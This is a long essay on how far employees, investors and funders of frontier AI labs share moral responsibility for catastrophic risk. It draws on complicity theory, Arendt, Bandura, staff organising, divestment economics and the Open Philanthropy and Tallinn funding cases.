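Suppose a lab does wrong by building and releasing a very powerful model, because it knows the risk of catastrophe is serious and has no good way to control the model. Many people would dispute this, but the assumption lets us compare how complicit different employees are. A pretraining researcher makes the next model more capable. An alignment researcher tries to get models to do what people intend. A product engineer builds the app that customers use, and a cook makes lunch. All four have heard the lab's own warnings.

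The pretraining researcher is responsible under every theory, and Lepora and Goodin might call her a co-principal. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who customise and install a tracking system for an oppressive regime. The facial recognition researcher contributes to harm that others do later, while the consultants are co-principals in it. If building the model is itself the wrong, the pretraining researcher is more like the consultants, because building it is her job.

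The alignment researcher is harder to judge. On Kutz's theory she is probably complicit, since she intends to do her part in producing the lab's model, even if she wishes nobody were building it. She might not be complicit if her work is a separate project, such as testing models for danger and publishing the results. On a causal theory, her complicity depends on the effects of her work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made models easier to control, but arguably also sped up the field. On Lepora and Goodin's account she shares little of the lab's purpose, but her responsibility factor (RF) is high because she understands the danger better than almost anyone.

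A product engineer's work brings in revenue, which attracts investment and pays for the next model. 80,000 Hours thinks building applications generally speeds up progress less directly than training larger models.

The lab's cook contributes something, since people who eat in the building presumably work a little longer, but on a causal theory this contribution is almost nothing. Kutz's theory gives a less clear answer, because the cook intends to do his job in the company, but it is unclear whether feeding the people who build the AI counts as taking part in building it.

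| | Kutz | Causal theories | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining researcher** | Complicit | Complicit, with a large contribution | Highly complicit or a co-principal |
| **Alignment researcher** | Complicit, unless her work is a separate project | Complicit if her work speeds up the building or release of the model | Complicit, with high responsibility but little shared purpose |
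| **Product engineer** | Complicit if selling the model is part of the project | Complicit, mostly through revenue | Complicit, and shares the commercial purpose |
| **Cook** | Depends on how widely we define the project | Barely complicit, if at all | Barely complicit |

Lepora and Goodin's formula doesn't settle whether the alignment researcher or the product engineer is more to blame. The next table uses invented scores from 0 to 1 for RF, CF and SP. Its last two columns give the blame for a wrong of badness 1 and a wrong of badness 10. For simplicity, the table treats the pretraining researcher as an accomplice.

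| | RF | CF | SP | Blame if BF = 1 | Blame if BF = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining researcher** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 5.85 |
| **Alignment researcher** | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 3.10 |
| **Product engineer** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.50 |
| **Cook** | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

If badness (BF) is 1, the product engineer deserves slightly more blame than the alignment researcher, because he shares more of the company's purpose. If BF is 10, the researcher deserves twice as much blame as the engineer, because she knows more and contributes more, and the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose (SP) by badness. The formula has no fixed scale, so which of them deserves more blame depends on an arbitrary choice. Sharing the purpose of a petty theft also adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre, which is odd unless SP already accounts for the difference.

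The formula also lacks a term for harm that the alignment researcher prevents, so her good work can count in her favour only when we judge her overall.

Staff may also be to blame for some of what their colleagues do. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan argue that people in a group are to blame for more of each other's contributions when they share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. These conditions seem common at a frontier lab, where people work toward a stated mission, review each other's code and openly discuss the risk of catastrophe. Collins and de Haan add that how much blame each person bears is a separate matter, mostly within that person's control. An alignment researcher and a pretraining researcher who share an office might therefore both be to blame for the same model, but to very different degrees.

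### What is the wrong if nothing has happened yet?

Lepora and Goodin discuss cases that involve a wrongful principal act. An AI catastrophe doesn't fit this well because it may never happen, and if it does, the immediate cause might be a terrorist, a government or an AI system that no longer follows instructions.

Criminal lawyers have a similar problem, because an accomplice often helps before the crime is committed. *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm* discusses the case of Maxwell, who guided men to a pub in Northern Ireland that they then attacked with a bomb. He knew they planned an attack but not what kind. The House of Lords upheld his conviction in 1978 because a bombing was one of the crimes he had foreseen. Lab employees also foresee several kinds of misuse without knowing which will happen. But Maxwell meant to help the attackers, and hardly anyone at a lab means to help terrorists.

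It matters less that someone else may take the final step. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* argues that a man who has his enemy killed is not less responsible just because another person freely chose to fire the gun.

A better solution is to treat the lab's decision to impose the risk as the principal wrong. Like a drunk driver who gets home safely, a lab can do wrong even if no accident follows, so an employee could already be complicit. But if the lab has a good enough reason, taking the risk isn't wrong, and its staff have nothing to be complicit in. The theories of complicity therefore identify who else is responsible if a lab is acting wrongly, but can't show that it is.

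A developer's complicity also depends on which of the lab's decisions was wrong. If the lab should never have trained the model, the pretraining researcher contributed to the wrong much more directly than the product engineer. If training the model was acceptable but the lab released it with a known weakness, the product engineer who shipped it contributed more directly. The pretraining researcher may have finished her work months earlier and expected the lab to fix the weakness before release.

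### Joining a lab despite the danger

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of advanced AI for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the written principles that guide them. He published his reasons for joining, which he did despite thinking there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building would destroy humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic could cause this or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that fact. He also thought the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

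He begins with Anthropic's effect on the world, which he thinks is positive on balance because a frontier lab can do valuable things that others can't do as well, such as studying frightening behaviour in the most advanced models, publishing the results and supporting good regulation. He weighs this against the ways Anthropic intensifies the race and brings dangerous systems closer. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly hurt its business. He is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

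Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to work for a lab depends on whether the lab does harm overall, because one person can do good inside a harmful organisation. He starts by assuming that an employee adds a little to whatever the organisation is doing, so someone who joins a harmful lab will usually do harm. But an individual's work may push in a different direction. Carlsmith thinks his would, because he is unusually well prepared for a new and difficult task. He acknowledges the serious objection that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their principles, in which case better principles won't help much.

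Carlsmith grants that even if joining a lab does more good than harm, it might still be impermissible, but he doesn't try to settle the question. He says he has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, and mentions Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic. If that intuition is reliable, the fact that a lab does harm on balance isn't enough to show that nobody should work there.

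This is the weakest part of Carlsmith's case, because people who think complicity is wrong will not share the intuition. Under Kutz's theory, Carlsmith is intentionally taking part in a project that, by his own account, a wiser world would not allow. Lepora and Goodin would judge him less harshly. They would score his responsibility high, since few people know more about the risk, but they would ask whether joining was still the best thing to do in a bad situation. His essay is also the kind of response Stanbury and colleagues have in mind, because in it he states and justifies his role and says where he disagrees with the company.

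He took some precautions. He can write freely about AI as long as he makes clear he speaks for himself, and needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there. He also hopes he will admit it and leave if he concludes joining was a mistake. But he decided to accept shares in the company for now, and admits they could bias his judgement. One reader objected that someone in such a job should not stand to lose a fortune if he judges that further training or release is unsafe.

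### Does safety work inside a lab do more harm than good?

Some critics think safety researchers like Hubinger make things worse. Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, apparently written in early 2024, that their work speeds up AI. Methods for inspecting and steering models help companies turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A company under competitive pressure can also move its safety researchers to other work. Ellen adds that a visible safety effort improves a lab's reputation with politicians and customers and helps it recruit idealistic people who then do capabilities work.

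Ellen also doubts that safety research can ever catch up with systems that keep growing more complex and connected. Much of the disagreement depends on whether it can. If it can't, even a small boost to a lab's speed or reputation makes the research harmful, but if it has a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe, only a very large boost would outweigh that.

In a reply to Ellen's post, 80,000 Hours disagrees that safety research at labs is harmful on balance, and adds that even non-safety jobs there can be the best career step for some people. Another commenter repeats the replaceability argument, saying that labs would use safety to improve their image anyway, only a little less effectively, and that a less careful person would take the job. He also argues that people in an organisation gradually come to share beliefs, so a lab whose staff hear persuasive warnings every day will take the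 danger more seriously. He thinks capabilities researchers may have more influence than safety researchers, because a warning is harder to dismiss when it comes from someone whose job isn't to worry.

Ellen answers that this treats joining a lab as only an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain, and might try to restrict them. He would rather have less talented people join. A comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* makes the related complaint that the most ethically motivated people might otherwise have accepted low pay in universities, where they could have criticised the labs and advised governments. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more safety researcher would hardly improve a lab's chances, and that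 a contract might stop her from taking an important discovery elsewhere.

Neither side has measured how much safety research speeds up AI or reduces the danger. Ellen's argument about speed seems strongest for work that makes models follow instructions better, because customers will pay for that. It is weaker for work that shows the public how models misbehave, because that does little to attract customers. His arguments about reputation and recruitment could apply to both kinds of work, since a lab can also advertise its openness. With effects this varied, a single verdict on all safety work is unlikely to be right.

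80,000 Hours also distinguishes between jobs. Its main guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, calls the decision complicated but recommends considering jobs that directly reduce catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, safety policy and protecting models from theft. 80,000 Hours thinks most other jobs, including building more powerful models, product work and operations, mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the lab's leaders and structure enough to feel very good about its effect on the world.

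This advice would favour taking the alignment researcher's job and avoiding the pretraining researcher's and the product engineer's. It would probably also favour avoiding the cook's, if catering counts as operations. The cook fares worse here than under a causal theory, but the advice is meant to help people reduce the risk through their careers, not to assign blame. The guide does touch on blame in its discussion of replaceability, where it says that common-sense morality gives you a strong reason not to do a job you believe is harmful, even if someone else would certainly do it.

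The 80,000 Hours guide advises people who join an AI lab to stay financially and psychologically able to leave, and to keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company. 80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

*80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with hiring, but that it might still make sense for some individuals to work there. These views are consistent because a charity that advertises a lab's jobs also gives the lab credibility, which a single employee hardly does.

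The charity 80,000 Hours has since become more urgent about AI. In July, its job board manager wrote in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that AI progress had created an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. That urgency makes work on AI more important, but it doesn't make a harmful job at a lab less harmful.

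80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people who already work at frontier labs that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It gives the example of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in response. Another example is Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work before becoming chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

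## Does a small or subordinate role remove responsibility?

An engineer at a frontier lab rewrites its training code to make models train faster. She agrees with her employer that AI could end in catastrophe, and when a friend asks why she does the work, she says she is just a cog. She could mean that her manager told her to do it, that her part is tiny, or that she can't see the whole project. People often treat these as one defence, but each can fail while the others hold.

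### Orders, small parts and partial knowledge

Her manager's instruction shifts some responsibility to him. He probably knows more about the project than she does, and no company could function if every engineer reopened every decision. Even soldiers are often entitled to rely on orders. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), quotes an Israeli military court's view that a soldier must disobey an order only if it is so plainly unlawful that a black flag seems to fly over it. An instruction to speed up some code is clearly not an order of that kind.

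A soldier who disobeys may face a court martial, while the engineer can at worst be fired. She has also already judged the project dangerous. Her manager's instruction explains why she worked on this code this month, but not why she works on frontier models at all.

Whether her part is tiny depends on what she compares it with. Suppose she makes training 2% more efficient at a lab with 5,000 employees. If the lab's progress also speeds up by 2%, it finishes a year's work about a week early. Dividing that year equally among the employees gives each of them less than two hours. Her contribution is about a hundred times larger, because it speeds up every model the lab trains. If a colleague would have found the same trick three months later, she has brought progress forward by less than two days, which is still about 25 times an average share. Most engineers never find a 2% improvement, and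 a lab's progress doesn't depend only on efficient training. But a junior engineer can easily contribute more than a vice-president. A small part reduces blame, as in the graded accounts of complicity, but removes it only if the part is close to nothing.

Not knowing how the whole system will be built or used is a good defence for some people. A worker who labels data through an agency may not know which lab will use it. Engineers can have a similar problem. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), interviews by Widder and Nafus suggest that people who build AI from separate components take responsibility only for the components they control and may ignore harm elsewhere.

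The engineer knows that faster training leads to more capable models, and she has heard the lab's leaders say that such models could be catastrophic. She doesn't know what customers will do with the next model or what the safety team has found, but she can ask about facts that matter, such as whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

Someone can still be to blame for a harm even if everyone in the company uses these defences. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing responsibility among roles and teams can dilute it until no single person is answerable. That is a serious problem for a court or a regulator, who may never work out who did what, but the engineer knows what she changed even if no investigator could reconstruct it.

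### Arendt's question for the cog

In 1961 an Israeli court tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. He argued in part that he had been a small cog in the Nazi state. Arendt, who reported on the trial, accepts that "cog" can accurately describe an official's place in a bureaucracy, since officials are expendable and someone else would have done Eichmann's job. But she argues that a court tries a person, and if he blames the system, the court will ask why he became a cog and why he remained one.

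Hannah Arendt also compared Eichmann to a criminal who cites murder statistics in his defence (discussed in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense*, 2016). The criminal may be right that someone was likely to be murdered there, but that gives him no reason to commit the murder.

Arendt agrees that the system can be a mitigating circumstance, as poverty can be for a thief. But she thinks "obedience" is the wrong word for what adults do in politics. A child obeys, while an adult who follows a leader supports him, and the leader would be helpless without that support. She would therefore ask the official why he supported the regime. She accepts complete powerlessness as an excuse for people who withdrew from public life and did nothing to stop the regime, but not for those who kept working for it.

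Some of the differences between lab staff and Nazi officials make lab staff more responsible. They are free to leave, and other employers want their skills. Their high pay lets them save enough to go, and someone who stays for the money is not acting under duress. Arendt accepted the cog theory's claim that each person in the system is expendable, but even that is false of the scarcest researchers. These points don't apply to everyone equally. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer is less free to leave than a colleague with millions in shares.

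Other differences make lab staff less responsible than Eichmann. He knew the trains were taking people to be killed, while the engineer believes only that a catastrophe is possible, and she may expect the same models to help cure diseases. She doesn't intend any harm. At worst she is reckless, which is usually less blameworthy than killing on purpose.

These differences also make Arendt's question easier to answer. The engineer might say that she joined because the benefits are worth the risk, or because her lab is more careful than its rivals. Whether or not these are good reasons, she is defending the work itself and no longer needs to call herself a cog.

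### How people stop feeling responsible

The psychologist Albert Bandura explains in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) how decent people can do harm without changing their moral standards. They stop applying those standards to what they are doing, which he calls moral disengagement.

People displace responsibility when they treat their actions as somebody else's decision. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and said that he took full responsibility. More participants obeyed to the end when the authority was nearby and seemed legitimate. Bandura adds that people who displace responsibility are often conscientious, and that the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the effects of their work.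 Engineers can likewise be scrupulous about bugs and deadlines without feeling responsible for what their work does.

Dividing up work diffuses responsibility. Each job seems harmless, and once it is routine, people think about how to do it efficiently rather than whether to do it. Making decisions as a group can have a similar effect. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let participants punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which nobody received. Participants chose stronger shocks when a group set the level jointly than when each person was individually responsible.

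Euphemisms make harm easier to ignore. Bandura's examples include "energetic disassembly", the nuclear industry's term for an explosion. Engineers at AI labs rarely need such euphemisms. "Improving throughput" accurately describes the optimisation engineer's work, but it leaves out what the throughput is for.

In advantageous comparison, people make their conduct look better by comparing it with something worse. A lab's staff can do this by comparing themselves with a less careful rival. Bandura describes how people justify violence by deciding that peaceful options won't work and that their own violence will prevent worse suffering caused by an enemy. He warns that such predictions are easily biased. The argument that a lab must race to keep someone worse from winning has much the same form.

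That doesn't make the argument false, since some rivals may be less careful. Bandura's theory explains why people might accept a convenient defence without good evidence, so it gives them a reason to check the defence but not to reject it. His examples are mostly atrocities and experiments in which the harm was immediate and obvious, so they may be a poor guide to people who work on an uncertain future risk.

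*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) found that a substantial share of the AI and software developers surveyed said they felt highly responsible for the ethical implications of their work. Such answers are easy to give and don't show that anyone acted differently. The practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describe "ethical fatigue", the strain of keeping up moral commitments in organisations that undervalue them. Repeated conflicts between principle and productivity lead people to disengage, resign or rationalise. If frontier labs are similar, some of their staff may have stopped objecting from exhaustion.

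### Can staff leave safety to the safety team?

Instead of saying she is a cog, the engineer could offer the better defence that she writes code while other people at the lab are responsible for safety. This division of labour is reasonable if those people can actually stop a dangerous project.

Victor Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) examines whether ethical oversight keeps its influence when companies compete hard. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using public material such as company policies, statements by executives and employees, journalism and academic papers. Frimpong coded this material by hand for each company's ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure on the company, staff's ability to escalate concerns, and what ultimately happened to ethical influence.

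Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company's formal oversight hardly affects its decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image, because a company can suppress ethics even if its commitments are sincere.

Frimpong concludes that all four companies had visible principles and review processes, but these were often only advisory, and pressure to release products quickly left less time for review. Google spread oversight across its engineering, legal, policy, product and research units, which made disputes harder to resolve. Frimpong says it also dismissed two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Leading safety researchers left OpenAI, and former employees questioned how much influence safety had there. Meta's oversight tended to respond to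 problems after release. Microsoft had well-established procedures and less visible conflict.

This is weak evidence that competition undermines oversight. Frimpong acknowledges that he worked alone and had no interviews or internal records. He also chose companies that had known controversies and faced strong competition. He has no company under little competitive pressure to compare them with, so he can't show that competition caused the problems. And if the theory is compatible with Microsoft's lack of visible conflict, it is hard to see what public evidence would count against the theory. The sample also excludes Anthropic, whose staff often say that theirs is the careful company.

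An employee can find out things that Frimpong couldn't. The engineer can ask whether the safety team has ever delayed a release, and whether it could delay a commercially important one. If she learns that it couldn't, she no longer has her reason for leaving safety to others.

### What staff can do together

One engineer who objects will probably change very little. But Arendt thought mass refusal could be an effective weapon even against a dictatorship, and a lab depends on far fewer people than a state does.

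In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days.

The staff had unusual advantages. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so their threat was credible and they would have lost little by carrying it out. Their demand was simple, and many of them had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares. Staff who wanted a slowdown would probably have to act against their financial interests, and rival labs would be less keen to hire them. The letter also shows that employees might not use their power to make a lab more cautious. The staff accused the board of incompetence, perhaps rightly, but they defeated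 a board whose job was to put humanity's interests before the company's.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract under which Google was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's. According to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, Google has since lifted its limits on military AI and agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose.

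Staff at Google DeepMind in London want a union, which would be more durable than a petition. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The company says it respects employees' right to choose and has acted in good faith. If the staff vote yes, the union will negotiate for 1,200 people (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). Organisers want the right to refuse projects, especially military ones, on ethical grounds.

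Sofia Liguori, who helped organise DeepMind's staff before she resigned in October, now thinks petitions weren't enough and the staff should have gone on strike. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes her work as far removed from weapons, since she used AI to route electricity more efficiently. She still felt she couldn't promote AI as a benefit to humanity while ignoring what the rest of the company did.

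Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for organising over catastrophic risk. Skilled researchers are so scarce that a lab would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to leave. American law also protects two or more non-supervisory employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. A lab could lawfully fire staff for striking over a safety issue unrelated to their working conditions, but the essay argues that losing dozens of researchers would hurt the lab too much.

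Staff could also act across companies, since a strike at one lab might give the lead to another. The essay argues that negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, so employees could make agreements that their employers can't. Some cooperation of this kind had begun by September 2026. The Irish Times reported that staff at several labs were meeting to discuss the risks and that a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was forming.

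In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that mass job losses from AI could lead labour movements around the world to demand an enforceable international ban on frontier research. Unemployment affects more people than the technical failures that worry safety researchers, and companies would find it harder to dismiss as a glitch. But gradual job losses might not produce a movement, because governments could make small concessions and workers might blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run. They admit that this is ethically dubious and that rapid unemployment might bring authoritarians to power.

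Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, whose paper on surviving AI prompted the proposal, doubt that it would work. Labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it permanently, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy, and any country that refuses to join a ban can expect faster growth. Fast automation could also make a ban harder, because an economy that relies heavily on AI will struggle to give it up.

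The optimisation engineer can't defend her work as a way of provoking the backlash, because she would be putting people out of work in the hope that they became angry enough to stop her, without telling them her plan. Her own job may also be at risk. As Astral Codex Ten points out, AI that can do AI research would replace researchers too, which might persuade colleagues who don't fear extinction to join a union. Such AI would also weaken their bargaining power, so staff who want to use that power have limited time to do so.

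### Is there a duty to organise?

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be to blame for failing to act together. If several train passengers could easily restrain an attacker together, none of them is excused by being unable to do it alone. When it isn't obvious what they should do, Held thinks they may still be to blame for not organising themselves well enough to decide.

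Lab staff are more like the people who don't yet know what to do. They disagree about whether a slowdown would help, but they share an employer and talk every day, so they could organise more easily than strangers could.

A thousand unorganised employees can't decide anything as a group, so it may seem odd to say that they have a duty. Sterri and Skjelbred avoid this difficulty by treating the AI safety community as almost a single agent, and they leave open what one person should do when others may not cooperate. A more modest answer is that each employee has a duty to take the steps she can. She can find out what her colleagues think, tell them what she would be willing to do, and join a group if there is one.

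A researcher doesn't have to risk her job alone. Suppose a strike would succeed if 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers took part. They could each sign a confidential pledge to stop work only if 300 people sign, so nobody would strike without knowing that enough others had joined. Signing carries little risk as long as the list stays secret, so it can be worth doing even if success is unlikely.

The duty to organise varies in strength from person to person. A researcher who has looked into the question and thinks a slowdown would help a more reckless developer has no duty to organise for one, but may still have reason to help create a group that could refuse to release a model all its members thought was unsafe. The duty is weaker for staff who would struggle to find another job, and stronger for well-known researchers whose names would persuade others to join.

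Employees of AI labs already affect how fast AI develops by building it, so withdrawing their work seems no less legitimate than continuing it. Outsiders might object that a few thousand well-paid employees have no right to decide the pace, and this is a good reason for staff to listen to people outside the labs.

If the engineer asks her colleagues and finds too few will join her, she can honestly say she is powerless to stop the lab. On Arendt's view, this would excuse her for not stopping it, but she would still have to explain why she keeps making its training code faster.

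## What are investors and philanthropic funders responsible for?

An engineer can speed up a lab's training code only if somebody has paid for the computers that run it, so investors and donors also contribute to the race. How much they contribute depends on who gets their money.

A lab gets money to spend on chips and staff when it sells new shares or accepts a grant, but not when one investor buys its shares from another. In Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, the company sold 956.35 million new shares at $83 each and existing holders sold 23.65 million, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026). Buyers paid about $79 billion to the company and $2 billion to the existing holders. Anyone who bought a share on the Nasdaq exchange the next day paid another investor.

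Trades between investors still help a lab indirectly. Labs pay their staff partly in shares and sell more shares when they need money, so a higher price lets them hire and build more. Early investors also take bigger risks if they expect to be able to sell later. But any one buyer has very little effect on the price.

A compute deal, in which a company supplies a lab with chips or data centres, is more like new money. It may matter more than cash, because when chips are scarce the lab may not be able to find another supplier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to future purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

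Money is easier to replace than people, because one investor's dollar buys the same chips as another's. The replaceability argument is therefore stronger for investors than for researchers, as long as other investors are waiting, and weakest for the first backers of an unproven company. It also doesn't cover what comes with the money, such as a respected name or a seat on the board.

### What happens when investors refuse

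Divestment means selling a company's shares, or refusing to buy them, on moral grounds. In the standard economic model, when some investors refuse a share, the others have to hold more of it. They then have more riding on one company and want a higher expected return in exchange, so the share price falls. This raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer to raise money. In a simple version of the model, the cost of capital rises by:

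`A × W × V × q/(1 − q)`

A is how strongly investors dislike risk, and W is the company's share of the stock market. V is the variance of the company's returns, a measure of how much they fluctuate, excluding what investors can offset by holding other shares. The variable q is the fraction of investors, measured by wealth, who refuse.

Suppose A is 3, W is 2% and V is 0.16. If a tenth of investors refuse, the cost of capital rises by 0.11 percentage points. For a company with steady profits and a cost of capital of 10%, the share price falls by about 1%. If half of investors refuse, the cost of capital rises by 0.96 percentage points and the share price falls by about 9%. But an investor who has a millionth of the market's wealth and refuses alone raises the cost of capital by only a millionth of a percentage point.

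In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that actual divestment raised the targeted companies' cost of capital by less than half a basis point (0.005 percentage points). To change the cost of capital by more than 1%, socially conscious investors would need to own over 80% of all investable wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen also found no detectable effect on companies' share prices when they joined or left an index of socially responsible firms.

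These estimates are for large listed companies with many willing buyers. Refusals to invest probably matter more to a lab that needs $100 billion at once, or to a start-up that only a few people believe in. Divestment may also hurt a company's reputation, as a researcher's refusal can.

### Voting instead of selling

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want to change a company should keep their shares and use their votes. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve everything their shareholders care about, not just the share price. They and Eleonora Broccardo compared selling shares with voting them in *Exit versus Voice* (2022).

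An invented example shows why voting can work better than selling. A lab would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, but doing so would cause $20 billion of expected harm to outsiders. A shareholder with a millionth of the company would gain $10,000. If her vote decides the matter, she can prevent $20 billion of expected harm by giving up $10,000, so she will vote to wait even if she cares very little about strangers. If she sells instead, someone else owns her shares and the release goes ahead. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that selling usually can't produce the best result for society, but voting can when most shareholders care at least slightly about other people and own small, diversified stakes.

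Buying shares to vote for caution only works if investors have enough votes. At Anthropic they don't, because its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote, as The Tech Portal reports. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A funder can also negotiate for influence directly. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with one other director.

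Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for its grant to OpenAI depended more on the partnership between them than on what the money would pay for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research and the study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share of funding it was providing because OpenAI had other large sources of income.

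If OpenAI could easily have managed without the grant, Open Philanthropy is less responsible for the grant's effects, but it is then unclear why OpenAI gave up a board seat. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argues that OpenAI was getting social approval in return from a funder known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he is right about the exchange, the grant's main harm was that it made OpenAI look safer to recruits and other donors.

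Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let outsiders discount Open Philanthropy's judgement, but it didn't make that judgement less biased.

Whether influence justifies a grant depends on how much the grant speeds up the race. Suppose again that losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If the grant brought progress forward by a day, it added 1/365 of a point. The board seat would have offset this if it had a 1-in-365 chance of lowering the risk by one point, which is a modest requirement. But if Open Philanthropy's approval helped OpenAI bring progress forward by a month, the seat would have needed a 1-in-12 chance of lowering the risk by that much.

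Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership partly by whether it made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and there is little public evidence of whether the partnership made such a difference. An anonymous defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from the time, said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that influence on a board is hard to prove. The defender also thought critics were wrong to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world, and has described the seat as a way to help with its governance at a crucial early time.

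The seat on OpenAI's board may have carried less influence than it appeared to in 2017. The board used its greatest power in 2023 when it dismissed Altman as CEO, but he returned within days.

### Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invested in AI companies because he was afraid of AI. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He told Semafor in 2023 (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*) that his philosophy had been to "displace money that doesn't care". He had mixed feelings about Anthropic, because he welcomed a safety-focused company but thought another competitor could speed up the race.

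An investor can displace more careless investors only if the company raises a fixed amount. If Anthropic wanted only $124 million, every dollar from Tallinn replaced a dollar from somebody else. If it took all the money it could get, his dollars added to the total. A fixed amount is plausible for a small research company in 2021, but hardly plausible for a company that raised over $100 billion in a week in 2026.

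Tallinn didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy staff member who shared his worries and served until 2024. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published a letter calling for a six-month pause, but neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab, but wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

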